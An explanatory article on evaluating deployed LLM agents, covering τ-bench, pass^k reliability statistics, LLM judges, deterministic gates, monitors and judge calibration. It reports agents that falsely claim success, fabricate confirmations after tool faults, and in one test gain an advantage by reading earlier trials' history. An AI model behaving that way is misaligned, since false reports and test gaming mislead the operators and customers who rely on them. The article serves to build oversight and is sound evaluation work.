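# Judges, graders and deterministic guardrails in the continuous evaluation of LLM agents

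## What is scored when an agent runs in production

An LLM agent is a large language model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that look up a record, send an email or change a row in a database. Companies use agents for customer support, programming and research. Unlike most conventional software, an agent can handle two identical requests differently, so teams can rely less on tests run before release and keep scoring the agent afterwards. They score it with code, other language models and human reviewers. They also put fixed checks before the actions they most want to prevent.

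*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. Each has a database, tools that read and write it, a written policy, and a second language model playing the customer. Under the airline's policy, a customer may cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, or at any time if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, business-class passengers may still cancel, but economy and basic economy passengers may do so only if they bought travel insurance and have a reason it covers, such as illness or bad weather. According to the policy, the booking system does not check these conditions, so the agent must.

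### A forbidden cancellation

Suppose a customer writes on the afternoon of 15 May to cancel a basic economy ticket because her plans have changed. She claims she booked it that morning, but she booked it on 12 May. She has no insurance and the flight is going ahead, so the agent should refuse.

The agent asks the customer for her user ID and reservation number and calls the get_reservation_details tool, which returns the fare class and booking date and shows that the reservation has no insurance. The agent overlooks the date. It lists what it is about to do, the customer confirms, and it calls cancel_reservation. That tool checks that the reservation exists, sets its status to cancelled and returns no error. The agent then tells the customer that her booking is cancelled and that the refund will arrive in five to seven business days.

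The trace, also called a transcript or trajectory, is the full record of the run: messages, tool calls, tool results and, where the team logs it, the model's reasoning. The outcome is the state of the world after the run. In the cancellation case, a row that should still be active is marked cancelled, and the airline has given a refund it did not owe. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction using an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The cancellation agent's closing message is polite and accurately describes what it did, so an operator who reads only that message will think the matter is resolved.

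This kind of failure is common, at least for weaker models. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran an agent built on the budget model gpt-4o-mini through the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong and no tool had raised an error. They trace these failures to tools that execute any well-formed call. If cancel_reservation had checked the booking date itself, the agent would have received an error and could have changed course.

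The closing message can also be false. An agent might announce a cancellation without ever calling cancel_reservation, which Advani (2026) calls false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. Advani sorted 9,876 τ²-bench traces from eight model families and found that 45% of the 393 airline failures ended in a claim of this kind. The share was 3% in a telecom domain where the simulated customer could check the state independently. Advani is cautious about that contrast because it rests on a single such domain and 15 cases.

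Broken tools can lead to the same behaviour. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6–26% of runs with an injected tool fault ended in a confident fabrication, and up to 38% did when the fault returned partial data. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) documents a travel booking in which the agent described a confirmation page it had never captured, added two "confirmed" events to a Google Calendar and reported the job as done.

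Scoring only the outcome would miss other defects. If the agent cancels an eligible booking without first asking the customer to confirm, the database is correct even though the agent broke the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison of databases cannot catch this. Advani cites Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27–78% of the runs that τ-bench had counted as successes. An outcome check can also fail an agent that serves the customer well. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a booking task because it found a loophole in the policy that was better for the customer than the expected answer, though an airline might not consider this a good run.

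### Why one run says little

An agent might grant a customer's request once and refuse the same request the next time. Part of this variation is deliberate, because a language model normally picks each next word at random from a weighted list. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. Some variation remains even then. *STALE* (2026) lists further causes: server nondeterminism, request batching, and differences between the endpoints that serve a model.

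In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently agents succeed or fail when they repeat a task. They ran every task five times at temperature zero, except with reasoning models, which have no temperature setting and ran at their defaults. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its consistency score is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails gets 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. Even occasional failures lower the score sharply, since four successes in five give only 0.36. Consistency was low across the 15 models tested, which were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and newer models were not reliably more consistent.

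Single runs can also mislead a team that is choosing between two agents. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares agents that diagnose the root causes of faults. One agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three passes over the same cases, and a rival scored between 66% and 71%, so a single pass of each could have put either ahead. Both ran on the weaker of two models, where 32–36% of cases came out right in some passes and wrong in others, compared with 7–8% on the stronger model. This result is more encouraging than Rabanser and colleagues' finding that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, but it comes from two models on one kind of task.

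When an agent's runs differ, it matters which part differs. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that received identical requests scored 0.87 out of 1 for choosing the same tools in the same order, and 0.69 for giving those tools the same arguments. The differences in arguments had no detectable relation to correctness in that study. That may not hold for an airline agent, where one wrong argument can cancel somebody else's booking. Yao and colleagues reviewed 36 failed retail runs of a gpt-4o agent by hand and attributed 55% of them to wrong arguments or wrong information.

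Errors can also accumulate over the steps of a run. If each step independently had a 98% chance of success, there would be about a 67% chance that all twenty steps in a run would succeed. This is only an illustration, because real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. Anthropic warns that mistakes "can propagate and compound" but gives no measurement. In τ-bench, retail tasks that needed more database writes did fail more often, which fits the warning, although such tasks may be harder for other reasons. The false calendar entries are a clear example, in which one unsupported claim became the input to two further actions.

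A score from before release also goes out of date. Rabanser and colleagues cite migrated databases, changed API formats and updated tool libraries as causes. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) adds customers who paraphrase, include irrelevant details and correct themselves halfway through, as well as the timeouts and rate limits that a controlled test leaves out. The team may also replace the underlying model. Agents therefore need both offline evaluation, which scores them on a fixed set of tasks before release, and online evaluation, which scores real traffic afterwards. The fixed tasks also need checking. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the original 50 τ-bench airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

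### The chance that every run succeeds

Yao and colleagues proposed a measure, pass^k, for services where customers expect the same treatment each time. It is the probability that k independent trials of a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of handling a given request correctly has a pass^5 of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If five customers make that request, there is roughly a 41% chance that the agent gets at least one of them wrong.

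The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds. For the same agent and k = 5, it is 0.99999. This measure suits programming tasks where a test can pick out the attempt that worked, but not tasks like cancelling an airline booking, which can't be done five times to keep the best attempt.

Raising 0.9 to the fifth power is valid only if the trials are independent and have equal odds of success. Leftover files, for example, or a memory limit that affects several trials at once can make the trials dependent. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude had gained an advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

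Some tasks are nearly always harder than others, so an agent's chance of success is rarely the same on every task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, must therefore be computed for each task and then averaged. Raising the average success rate to the power k generally gives a different result. If an agent's chance of success is 1.0 on one task and 0.8 on another, the average is 0.9, and 0.9^5 is about 0.59, but pass^5 is (1 + 0.33)/2, or about 0.66. The gap can be much wider. The gpt-4o-mini agent that Reddy and colleagues tested succeeded in 29.6% of single runs and had a pass^5 of 8.0%, whereas equal chances on every task would have given about 0.2%. It succeeded in all five runs on 4 of the 50 tasks, and seldom or never succeeded on many others.

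A task's true success rate is unknown, so a team estimates pass^k from repeated runs. If c of n runs succeed, the unbiased estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. With four successes in five runs and k = 2, that is 6/10, or 0.60. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 gives 0.64, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

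They also work out how far an average score can be trusted as an estimate for the wider population of tasks. With M tasks and N runs of each, the variance of the mean success rate is

(τ² + q/N) / M,

where τ² is the variance of the true odds from task to task and q is the average noise of a single run. More runs shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error came to 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, almost three times too small. A team that reruns the same twenty cancellation requests every night learns a great deal about those twenty and not much about the next customer.

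### Graders and guardrails

Anything that scores a trace or an outcome is a grader. It can be code, a language model or a person.

τ-bench grades with code. It compares the final database with a goal state that its authors worked out beforehand, which is quick, cheap and repeatable. Code can also be brittle: Anthropic describes a grader that rejected the answer 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. In production there is a more basic difficulty, since nobody has prepared a goal state for a request that a customer has just typed. A team can still write the rule itself as code. For every cancelled reservation, a script can look up the booking time, the fare class and the insurance, and flag the ones that were not eligible. It cannot settle whether a customer's illness was a covered reason if that information exists only in the conversation.

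A judge, a language model used as a grader, can read the conversation. This practice began with scoring dialogue. The judge receives the trace and a rubric, a list of written criteria such as "the agent checked the booking date before cancelling" or "the agent explained the refusal clearly". It can grade free text, but it costs more than code and its verdict can vary between calls. Human reviewers are slower and more expensive still, and teams use them largely to check the judge.

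All of these graders run after the agent has acted. By the time a nightly script flags the cancellation, the airline may have resold the seat. A guardrail is a component that can block, change or escalate an agent's action or output. Two kinds act on a proposed tool call before it runs. A gate is code that takes the call and the current state of the database and returns "allow" or "reject". An approval classifier makes the same decision with a model. A monitor is a judge that reads live or finished traces to raise alerts. The table applies each of them to the forbidden cancellation.

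| | Before the action runs | After the action has run |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | Gate: looks up the booking date, fare class and insurance, and rejects the call to cancel_reservation | Code grader: finds a cancelled reservation that was not eligible, and marks the run as defective |
| **Model-based** | Approval classifier: reads the proposed call with its context, and allows or blocks it | Judge: scores the trace against a rubric. Monitor: does so on traffic and raises an alert |

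A monitor that reads live traces may catch a run before its next action, but it still belongs on the right because it reacts to steps the agent has already taken. "Deterministic" means only that the same input always gets the same verdict, so a gate with a badly written rule will block legitimate cancellations every time.

### Counting a grader's mistakes

To find out how far to trust a judge, a team has human reviewers and the judge label the same traces, called a calibration set. For example, the set might hold 100 cancellation traces, 10 of which the reviewers consider defective. A positive here means a defect, and a flag means the judge has labeled a trace defective.

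| | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers find a defect** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Reviewers find no defect** | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| **Total** | 17 | 83 | 100 |

This table is called a confusion matrix. Prevalence, the true share of defective runs, is 10/100, or 10%. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of defective runs that the judge flags, here 8/10, or 80%, so the miss rate is 20%. Specificity is the share of sound runs that the judge does not flag, here 81/90, or 90%, so the false-positive rate is 10%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are defective, here 8/17, or 47%, so more than half of the judge's flags are false alarms.

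Precision depends heavily on prevalence. If 1% of 10,000 runs are defective, the same judge, with the same recall and specificity, flags 80 of the 100 defective runs and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones, so precision drops to 7.5%. The raw flag rate is also a poor estimate of how often the agent fails. In the table, the judge flags 17% of runs when 10% are defective. A team can correct for this statistically once it knows the judge's error rates.

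Many papers treat a successful run as the positive class, as pass^k does, so their "recall" is the share of successful runs that the grader passes, which is specificity as defined above.

The share of traces on which judge and reviewers agree is a tempting single number, and here it is 89%. But a judge that never flags anything would agree with the reviewers on 90% of these traces and would miss every defect. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

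κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the reviewers each kept their overall flagging rate but assigned flags at random. For the judge that never flags, both are 0.90 and kappa is 0. For the judge in the table, pₑ is 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.764, so kappa is (0.89 − 0.764)/0.236, or about 0.53. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

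Very different graders can thus have almost the same raw agreement. Advani compared automatic labels with human ones on 200 failed runs, half labelled as false success and half as honest failure. The labels matched on 91.5% of the runs, and Advani reports a kappa of 0.86 (the formula gives 0.83 for two evenly split labels). Kappa also changes with the share of defective runs, even when the judge stays the same. For a judge with 80% recall and 90% specificity, kappa is 0.70 if half the runs are defective, 0.53 if 10% are and 0.12 if 1% are, so two kappas are hard to compare unless their samples contain a similar share of defects.

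## How teams grade live agents: guides, documentation and surveys

Teams usually run the cheap graders on every trace and the expensive ones on a selection. For the airline agent, sending every live trace to a judge and every flagged trace to a reviewer would soon become expensive.

### From a logged trace to a blocked release

The first step is to log the trace, which must include the messages and the arguments and results of every tool call. In the forbidden cancellation, for example, the true booking date appears only in the result of get_reservation_details. Logging the prompt and model versions also helps the team see whether a defect appeared when either one changed.

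Code then checks every trace. A script that applies the airline's eligibility rules flags the cancellation of 15 May, provided it uses the booking and flight data as they stood at the time. Each run costs almost nothing, so sampling is unnecessary. Langfuse, a company that makes software for tracing and evaluating agents, recommends using code for anything code can decide, judges for questions of meaning, and human labels to calibrate both.

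The judge reads only a sample of traces. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 conversations a day, 300 of which involve a cancellation. A random sample of 200 would contain about six cancellations, too few to assess how well the agent handles them. The team can stratify the sample, drawing 100 traces from the cancellations and 100 from everything else, but it must then weight the results by each group's share of traffic. If the judge flags 10 of the 100 cancellations and 2 of the 100 others, the flag rate for all traffic is 0.03 × 10% + 0.97 × 2%, or about 2.2%. The unweighted rate would be 6%. Estimating how often a rare defect occurs takes a much larger sample than 200 traces.

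Teams can also send the judge any trace with a tool error or a customer complaint. Defects are common in these traces, but teams can't use them to estimate how often the agent fails overall, and some defects cause neither an error nor a complaint. In the forbidden cancellation, for example, the tool returned no error, and the customer got the refund she wanted, so she has no reason to complain.

The judge scores the agent's traces asynchronously, after the customer has received an answer, so a judge that takes half a minute doesn't delay the reply. If too many runs fail, the system alerts the team.

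For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with deployed agents. All the teams that used a judge paired it with human review. The judge scored its confidence in each response, and experts reviewed the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Only the random sample lets experts find defects that the judge confidently missed.

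*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares a judge alone, people alone and the two combined on a production agent, using independently reviewed labels as the reference. The paper reports how well each method identifies completed tasks. For uncompleted tasks, its figures imply that the judge alone caught about 87% and wrongly flagged 46% of completed tasks. People alone caught 65% and wrongly flagged 27%. The combination caught 85%, nearly as many as the judge alone, and wrongly flagged 23%, half the judge's rate. But the percentages are consistent with as few as 78 tasks and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so it is hard to establish how much the judge and the reviewers add to each other.

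When a reviewer confirms a defect, the team turns the trace into a test case. For the forbidden cancellation, it sets up a simulated database with an uninsured basic economy booking that is three days old, replays the customer's request, and checks that the reservation remains active. It should also add a case where the customer is eligible to cancel, since the team could otherwise easily pass the test by making the agent refuse everyone. Anthropic warns that testing a behavior in only one direction skews the agent in that direction. It also says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures are enough to start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects.

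The team runs this suite before releasing each change to the prompt, model or tools, and holds back a version that fails. Anthropic calls these tests regression evals and expects a pass rate near 100%. It keeps them separate from capability evals, which start with a low pass rate and measure progress on tasks the agent still struggles with. Both kinds need more than one run per test, because an agent that still grants the forbidden cancellation one time in five would usually pass a single run.

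### Anthropic's advice on choosing graders

Anthropic's guide of January 2026 deals mainly with tests that teams run during development, without real users, but most of its advice on graders also applies to live traces. Code-based graders include string matches, unit tests, checks of the final state or tool calls, and counts of turns and tokens. They are cheap, repeatable and easy to debug. Model-based graders can score a trace against a rubric, compare it with a reference answer or another trace, or vote as a panel, but teams have to calibrate them against human grades.

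Human graders range from subject experts to crowdworkers. Anthropic calls their judgement the gold standard, but the 65% recall of the human reviewers above suggests some caution about that label. Anthropic prefers to grade with code where possible and a model where necessary, and to use people judiciously for additional validation.

A team can require all graders to pass, or add up weighted scores. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit is useful for comparing two versions of an agent, but it works badly for prohibitions because a high mark for politeness could offset a forbidden cancellation.

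The right mix depends on the kind of agent.

| Kind of agent | What code can check | Where a judge helps |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Whether the tests pass; static analysis for errors and security flaws | Code quality; how the agent uses tools and deals with the user |
| Conversational | The final state of a ticket or refund; the number of turns | Tone, clarity, and whether answers rest on tool results |
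| Research | Questions with one right answer, such as a company's quarterly revenue | Unsupported claims, gaps in coverage, coherence |
| Computer use | Page addresses, files, settings and database contents after the run | Anthropic gives no example |

Conversational agents usually need a second model to play the customer in tests, as in τ-bench. Experts may disagree about whether a research agent's report is comprehensive, and the facts it relies on keep changing, so Anthropic advises calibrating the judge often. For computer-use agents, Anthropic recommends checking the database behind the page, because a confirmation page can appear even when no order went through.

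Anthropic advises teams to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took. Its engineers found that tests for an exact sequence of tool calls were brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test designers did not foresee. Yet its example refund test requires a call that verifies the customer's identity and caps the refund at $100. This is consistent with the advice if a team grades only the parts of the path that the policy prescribes. The airline's agent, for example, must get an explicit yes before it calls cancel_reservation, but it can look up the reservation before or after asking why the customer wants to cancel.

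The guide's strongest advice is to read transcripts. When a run fails, only the transcript shows whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found overly rigid grading, ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and the software around the model was made less restrictive, so the grading errors may explain only part of the rise.

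Anthropic also cites tasks from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grader passed only runs that exceeded it. Models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. Such errors are probably harder to spot in production, where there is no reference solution to prove that a run can pass. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week, though it admits that this takes time, covers traffic unevenly and tires reviewers.

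### What an online evaluator consists of

Grafana's *Set up and monitor online evaluation* describes one commercial version of the loop. An evaluator scores a response in one way, which can be a judge with a prompt, a check that structured output has the right format, a search for a text pattern, or a simple rule such as a length limit. An evaluation applies one or more evaluators to live traffic and specifies a trigger, matching conditions, a sampling rate and what to do with the results. By default it matches all traffic. A team that wants a stratified sample could create one evaluation for cancellations and another for everything else, each with its own rate, provided the matching conditions can separate the two. The team can also run a code check before the judge.

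The judge returns a score, and the software converts it to a pass or fail using a threshold the team sets. The team can therefore tighten the threshold without rewriting the judge's prompt.

The judge's input matters more. Grafana's sample prompt supplies the customer's latest message and the agent's response and asks for a quality rating from 1 to 5. In the case of the forbidden cancellation, that judge could not know the booking date. Grafana also offers a detailed transcript of a turn, with tool arguments and results. Even this might not be enough, because the agent looked up the reservation in an earlier turn, before the customer confirmed. The safest choice here is Grafana's option to score whole conversations.

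Grafana gives the example of an alert that notifies the team when fewer than 90% of evaluations pass. A judge with the 90% specificity of the earlier example would pass only 90% of a flawless agent's runs, so this alert would go off at random. If the agent then began making forbidden cancellations in 1% of runs, the pass rate would drop by only 0.7 percentage points. Such an alert can reveal a prompt change that breaks many conversations at once. For a rare but serious defect, a team would do better to alert on every case the code check finds.

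Grafana can automatically add failed conversations to a collection for review, and users can then promote them to test cases. It also supplies ready-made judge prompts. One of them fails a run if the final response claims an outcome that the tool results contradict or do not contain, which Advani calls "false success". Grafana tells users to start by sending such failures to reviewers and to adapt the prompts to their own policies. Its page gives no error rates for the prompts, so teams still have to measure them on their own traces.

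### A rubric for cancellations

In the airline example, code should check the customer's user ID, booking time, fare class, insurance and flight status. These are all database fields, which a judge could only copy, possibly with errors.

The judge answers the questions that depend on the conversation. Each answer must be "yes", "no" or "insufficient evidence" and must cite the numbered trace steps that support it.

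1. Did the agent list the details of the cancellation and receive an explicit yes before it called cancel_reservation? Cite the agent's message, the customer's reply and the call.
2. Did the customer give a reason that the travel insurance covers, such as illness or bad weather? Cite the customer's message. (Code asks this only when insurance is the sole ground for cancelling.)
3. Does a tool result or the written policy support every statement the agent made about the booking, the refund and the rules? Cite each statement and its support, or the statement that lacks it.
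4. Did the agent tell the customer that it had cancelled the booking? Cite the message. (Code then compares the answer with the database.)
5. Did the agent explain which condition the booking failed to meet? Cite the explanation. (Code asks this only when the agent refused.)

The forbidden cancellation would probably pass this rubric, because the customer confirmed, the agent described its action accurately, and the database matches the closing message. Only the code check on the booking date fails the run. Adding a question about eligibility to the rubric might let the judge catch the violation, but the judge might also accept the customer's claim that she had booked that morning.

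Anthropic recommends giving the judge an option such as "Unknown" so that it does not invent an answer when it lacks information. The team should count these answers separately and send them to a reviewer. If the judge suddenly starts answering "Unknown" to one question much more often, a field may have gone missing from the log.

The argument for yes-or-no questions is based on Anthropic's observation that vague rubrics produce inconsistent judgements. Two reviewers can mean different things by a 3 out of 5, and the number alone doesn't show a developer what to fix. A practitioner interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) made a similar complaint and wanted the judge to point to the specific experience that had gone wrong. The citations serve that purpose by letting a reviewer go straight to the cited steps. Software can check that those steps exist and are in the right order, but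 a correct citation does not prove that the judge understood the step. The rubric also can't record defects that its questions don't cover.

Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each dimension. Grading five dimensions could mean sending the same long trace to a model five times.

### One model call per trace

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a system at Huawei that takes the opposite approach. Code first shortens the trace, then a single judge makes all the assessments in one call.

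The setup runs once for each domain. Code collects the outputs of past steps, replaces variable details such as timestamps and identifiers, and groups nearly identical outputs. A language model then writes pattern rules that label an output as a warning or an error. For each new trace, code converts the log into numbered steps and applies the rules. Steps that match no rule count as "ok". The judge receives the flagged steps and their neighbours as hints.

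Code next cuts the trace to 50,000 characters. It compresses tables and logs, replaces repeated text with a short reference, and then trims the longest outputs, starting with the "ok" steps and touching the errors last. Each step keeps a minimum length that depends on its label. Within a long output, the code repeatedly picks the passage u with the highest value of

λ · sim(u, a) − (1 − λ) · max sim(u, v),

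where sim measures similarity, a is the task together with the step's input, and v ranges over the passages already chosen. The first term favours relevant passages and the second penalises repetition, with λ setting the balance. The judge then returns rubric scores, the steps where the run went wrong, failure categories and a probable root cause.

Phan and colleagues used 73 failed runs that people had annotated to compare this with AgentRx, which makes several model calls per trace. Of the runs, 29 were from τ-bench retail and 44 were in the style of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from Microsoft. The table shows the results with GPT-5-mini as the judge and the results of the pattern rules alone.

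| | AgentRx | Single call | Pattern rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one reported failure, Magentic-One | 98% | 98% | 57% |
| Runs with at least one reported failure, retail | 86% | 90% | 31% |
| Annotated failures located within three steps, Magentic-One | 45% | 83% | 48% |
| Annotated failures located within three steps, retail | 59% | 82% | 55% |
| Cost for all 73 runs | $2.46 | $0.42 | – |
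| Time for all 73 runs | 4 h 27 min | 31 min | – |

The location figures cover only the runs in which the method reported a failure. At these prices, judging 10,000 runs a day would cost about $57 with the single call and $337 with AgentRx. With the cheaper model DeepSeek-v4-flash, it would cost about $15. A single call took 12 to 63 seconds, which is acceptable for scoring runs afterwards but far too slow for checking a tool call before it runs while a customer waits.

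The savings are convincing, but the evidence on quality is weaker. Every run in the test had failed, so a grader that reported a failure on every trace would have scored 100% in the first two rows. The study therefore gives no false-positive rate, which a team needs before using a judge on traffic that is mostly sound. The location score also doesn't penalize naming extra steps. In one retail run, the customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose and the agent cancelled the whole order. LiteTrajEval named three steps, including the one the annotators had marked. AgentRx named a single step, where the agent had broken an unrelated rule. Phan and colleagues also ran AgentRx in its cheapest configuration, which may have reduced its accuracy.

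The pattern rules' low detection rate fits Reddy and colleagues' finding that many failures produce no error. But these rules check only for suspicious output, and a script that encodes the airline's cancellation policy would do better on the defects it covers.

Shortening a trace can remove evidence the judge needs. The lookup that returned the booking date on 15 May raised no error, so LiteTrajEval would label it "ok" and put it among the first outputs to trim. A reservation record is short and would probably survive, but a decisive line in a long output that looks normal might be cut. The system also missed several failures that began with the customer, such as wrong information or a missing confirmation. Phan and colleagues attribute this to a prompt that focuses on the agent and its tools. They did not test whether separate judges for each criterion would have been more accurate, so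 the choice between their design and Anthropic's advice remains open.

At Huawei, the system scores every run of an internal agent that investigates cloud incidents. The agent completes hundreds of runs a day, each with several dozen steps. Small open-weight models were enough to keep costs and delays down. The reported failures looked plausible when checked by hand, but nobody has yet labelled these traces step by step.

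### What teams report doing

Surveys suggest that many teams log traces and far fewer score live traffic. LangChain, which sells evaluation software, received 1,340 responses to its *State of Agent Engineering* survey in November and December 2025. It found that 89% of organisations had some form of observability, meaning software that records what a running system does, and 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls. Only 52% ran offline evaluations and 37% ran online ones. Among those with agents in production, 45% evaluated online and 23% did no evaluation. LangChain's earlier survey, *State of AI Agents*, reported 40% for offline and 33% for online evaluation, which suggests growth, though the two groups of respondents may differ.

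Pan and colleagues, who had no evaluation product to sell, collected 306 questionnaires between July and October 2025, 86 of them about agents in production or in a pilot. Human review was the most common form of evaluation at 74%, followed by judges at 52% and rules at 42%, but only 31 respondents answered that question. Even for a random sample, a 95% confidence interval around the 74% would run from about 57% to 86%, and this sample came largely through the researchers' own networks and events. "Human review" also includes experts who approve an agent's suggestion before anyone acts on it, so the figure mixes grading with guardrails. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no set of test tasks with expected outputs, which the last step of the loop requires.

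In larger companies, live scoring of correctness seems to be rarer still. *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), by the technology publication VentureBeat, surveyed 157 organisations with at least 100 employees in June 2026. Of these, 23% automatically checked whether the agent's live answers were right, while 51% monitored only whether the agent was functioning. Half had released an agent or another language-model feature that passed their internal evaluations and then failed a customer. In Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026), 52% of the engineers and developers surveyed discovered problems through customer complaints, and 47% could easily trace a failure from end to end. Monte Carlo sells observability software, so it has an interest in these numbers.

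Companies also differ on how much to let automated evaluation decide. In VentureBeat's June survey, 66% let low-risk agents deploy changes on automated evaluation alone or were building towards it. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports 75% for July and 56% for August. These differences may reflect who answered as much as any change of mind, because the June sample was small and self-selected and the August figure covers only organisations that deploy autonomous agents.

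None of these surveys measured whether the graders caught defects, and common practice is poor evidence that they do. In a survey commissioned by the communications company Sinch, for example, 74% of more than 2,500 business leaders had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent, according to ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service*. The share was 81% among organisations that described their guardrails as fully mature. A Sinch executive said this was because these companies notice failures sooner. They may instead have built their guardrails after an earlier failure, or run more agents and so have more to roll back. A survey that asks everyone once cannot separate these explanations. To find out whether a judge catches failures, a team needs traces in which somebody has identified the defects independently of the judge.

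## The statistics of an imperfect judge

Once a team has such traces, it can measure its judge's error rates and use them to correct the flag rate. The correction takes one line of algebra, but the corrected rate is often very uncertain and goes out of date.

### From flag rate to prevalence

Flags come from two groups of runs. If P is the prevalence, R the recall and S the specificity, the judge correctly flags a share P·R of all runs and wrongly flags a share (1 − P)(1 − S). The flag rate F is the sum of the two:

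F = P·R + (1 − P)(1 − S) = (1 − S) + P(R + S − 1).

Solving for P gives

P = (F + S − 1) / (R + S − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026). They count correct responses as positives, so what they call sensitivity is called specificity here, and vice versa.

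Suppose the airline's judge has a recall of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.95, and flags 8% of runs. The true defect rate is then P = (0.08 − 0.05)/0.55, or about 5.5%. Out of 10,000 runs, 545 are defective and the judge flags 327 of them. It also flags 473 of the 9,455 sound runs, so only 327 of its 800 flags, or 41%, are correct.

The flag rate overstates the defect rate here because prevalence is below about 11%, where this judge's false alarms outnumber its missed defects. Above that, the misses outnumber the false alarms and the flag rate is too low. For any judge, the two errors balance when prevalence is (1 − S)/((1 − S) + (1 − R)).

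The denominator, R + S − 1, is called Youden's J. It is the rate at which the judge flags defective runs minus the rate at which it flags sound ones. With J at 0.55, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate moves the estimate by 1.8 points. If recall were only 0.10, J would be 0.05 and the same error would move the estimate by 20 points. At J = 0 the formula divides by zero. The judge then flags both kinds of run equally often, as it would if it never flagged anything, so its flags contain no information about which runs are defective.

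J can be very low in practice. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge another model's reasoning on biology exam questions and measured a J of 0.09. The 95% interval for the other model's corrected accuracy ran from 0 to 100%.

The estimate can also be negative. If the airline's judge flags only 4% of runs, the formula gives (0.04 − 0.05)/0.55, or −1.8%. This can easily happen by chance when defects are very rare. But if it persists over many thousands of runs, the judge's specificity on live traffic must be higher than the calibration set suggested, and the team should measure it again. Lee and colleagues cut their interval off at 0 and 1, which is sensible for a published figure, but the team should keep the raw value because it can show that the calibration no longer matches live traffic.

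### Two sources of uncertainty

A dashboard that shows 5.5% usually gives no margin of error. If it does, the margin often reflects only the number of runs the judge has scored. Lee and colleagues also count the uncertainty in recall and specificity, which the team has estimated from a limited number of human labels. For n judged runs and a calibration set with a defective and b sound traces, the variance of the estimate is approximately

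[F(1 − F)/n + P²·R(1 − R)/a + (1 − P)²·S(1 − S)/b] / J².

With 10,000 judged runs and 200 calibration traces, half of them defective, the first term alone would give 5.5% plus or minus 1 point. With all three terms, the margin is 7.5 points. Nearly all of that comes from the specificity term, because most runs are sound, so a small error in the false-positive rate affects many of them. Lee and colleagues' full interval also adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes it more reliable in small samples. For these numbers it runs from 0 to about 12%. Judging a million more runs would hardly narrow this interval.

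*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a real case in which the correction used 48 calibration rows for each of the two conditions compared. The corrected interval for the difference included zero. More calibration rows would have narrowed the interval, but they would not have shown that the error rates measured on those rows also held for the larger set.

Lee and colleagues suggest a way to divide the labelling effort. The team first labels a small pilot set, for example ten traces of each kind, to get rough error rates. It then aims for a ratio of defective to sound traces of about

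a/b = F/(1 − F) × √((1 − R)/(1 − S)).

For the airline's judge this is about 0.25, or 40 defective traces and 160 sound ones, and the margin falls from 7.5 to 6.1 points. A random sample of 200 would contain about 11 defective traces and 189 sound ones, and the same formula also gives a margin of about 6.1 points. So at low prevalence the rule is mostly useful for avoiding balanced calibration sets. A team that wants extra defective traces also can't just pick them from the judge's flags, because the judge caught every defect among them and its recall would come out as 100%.

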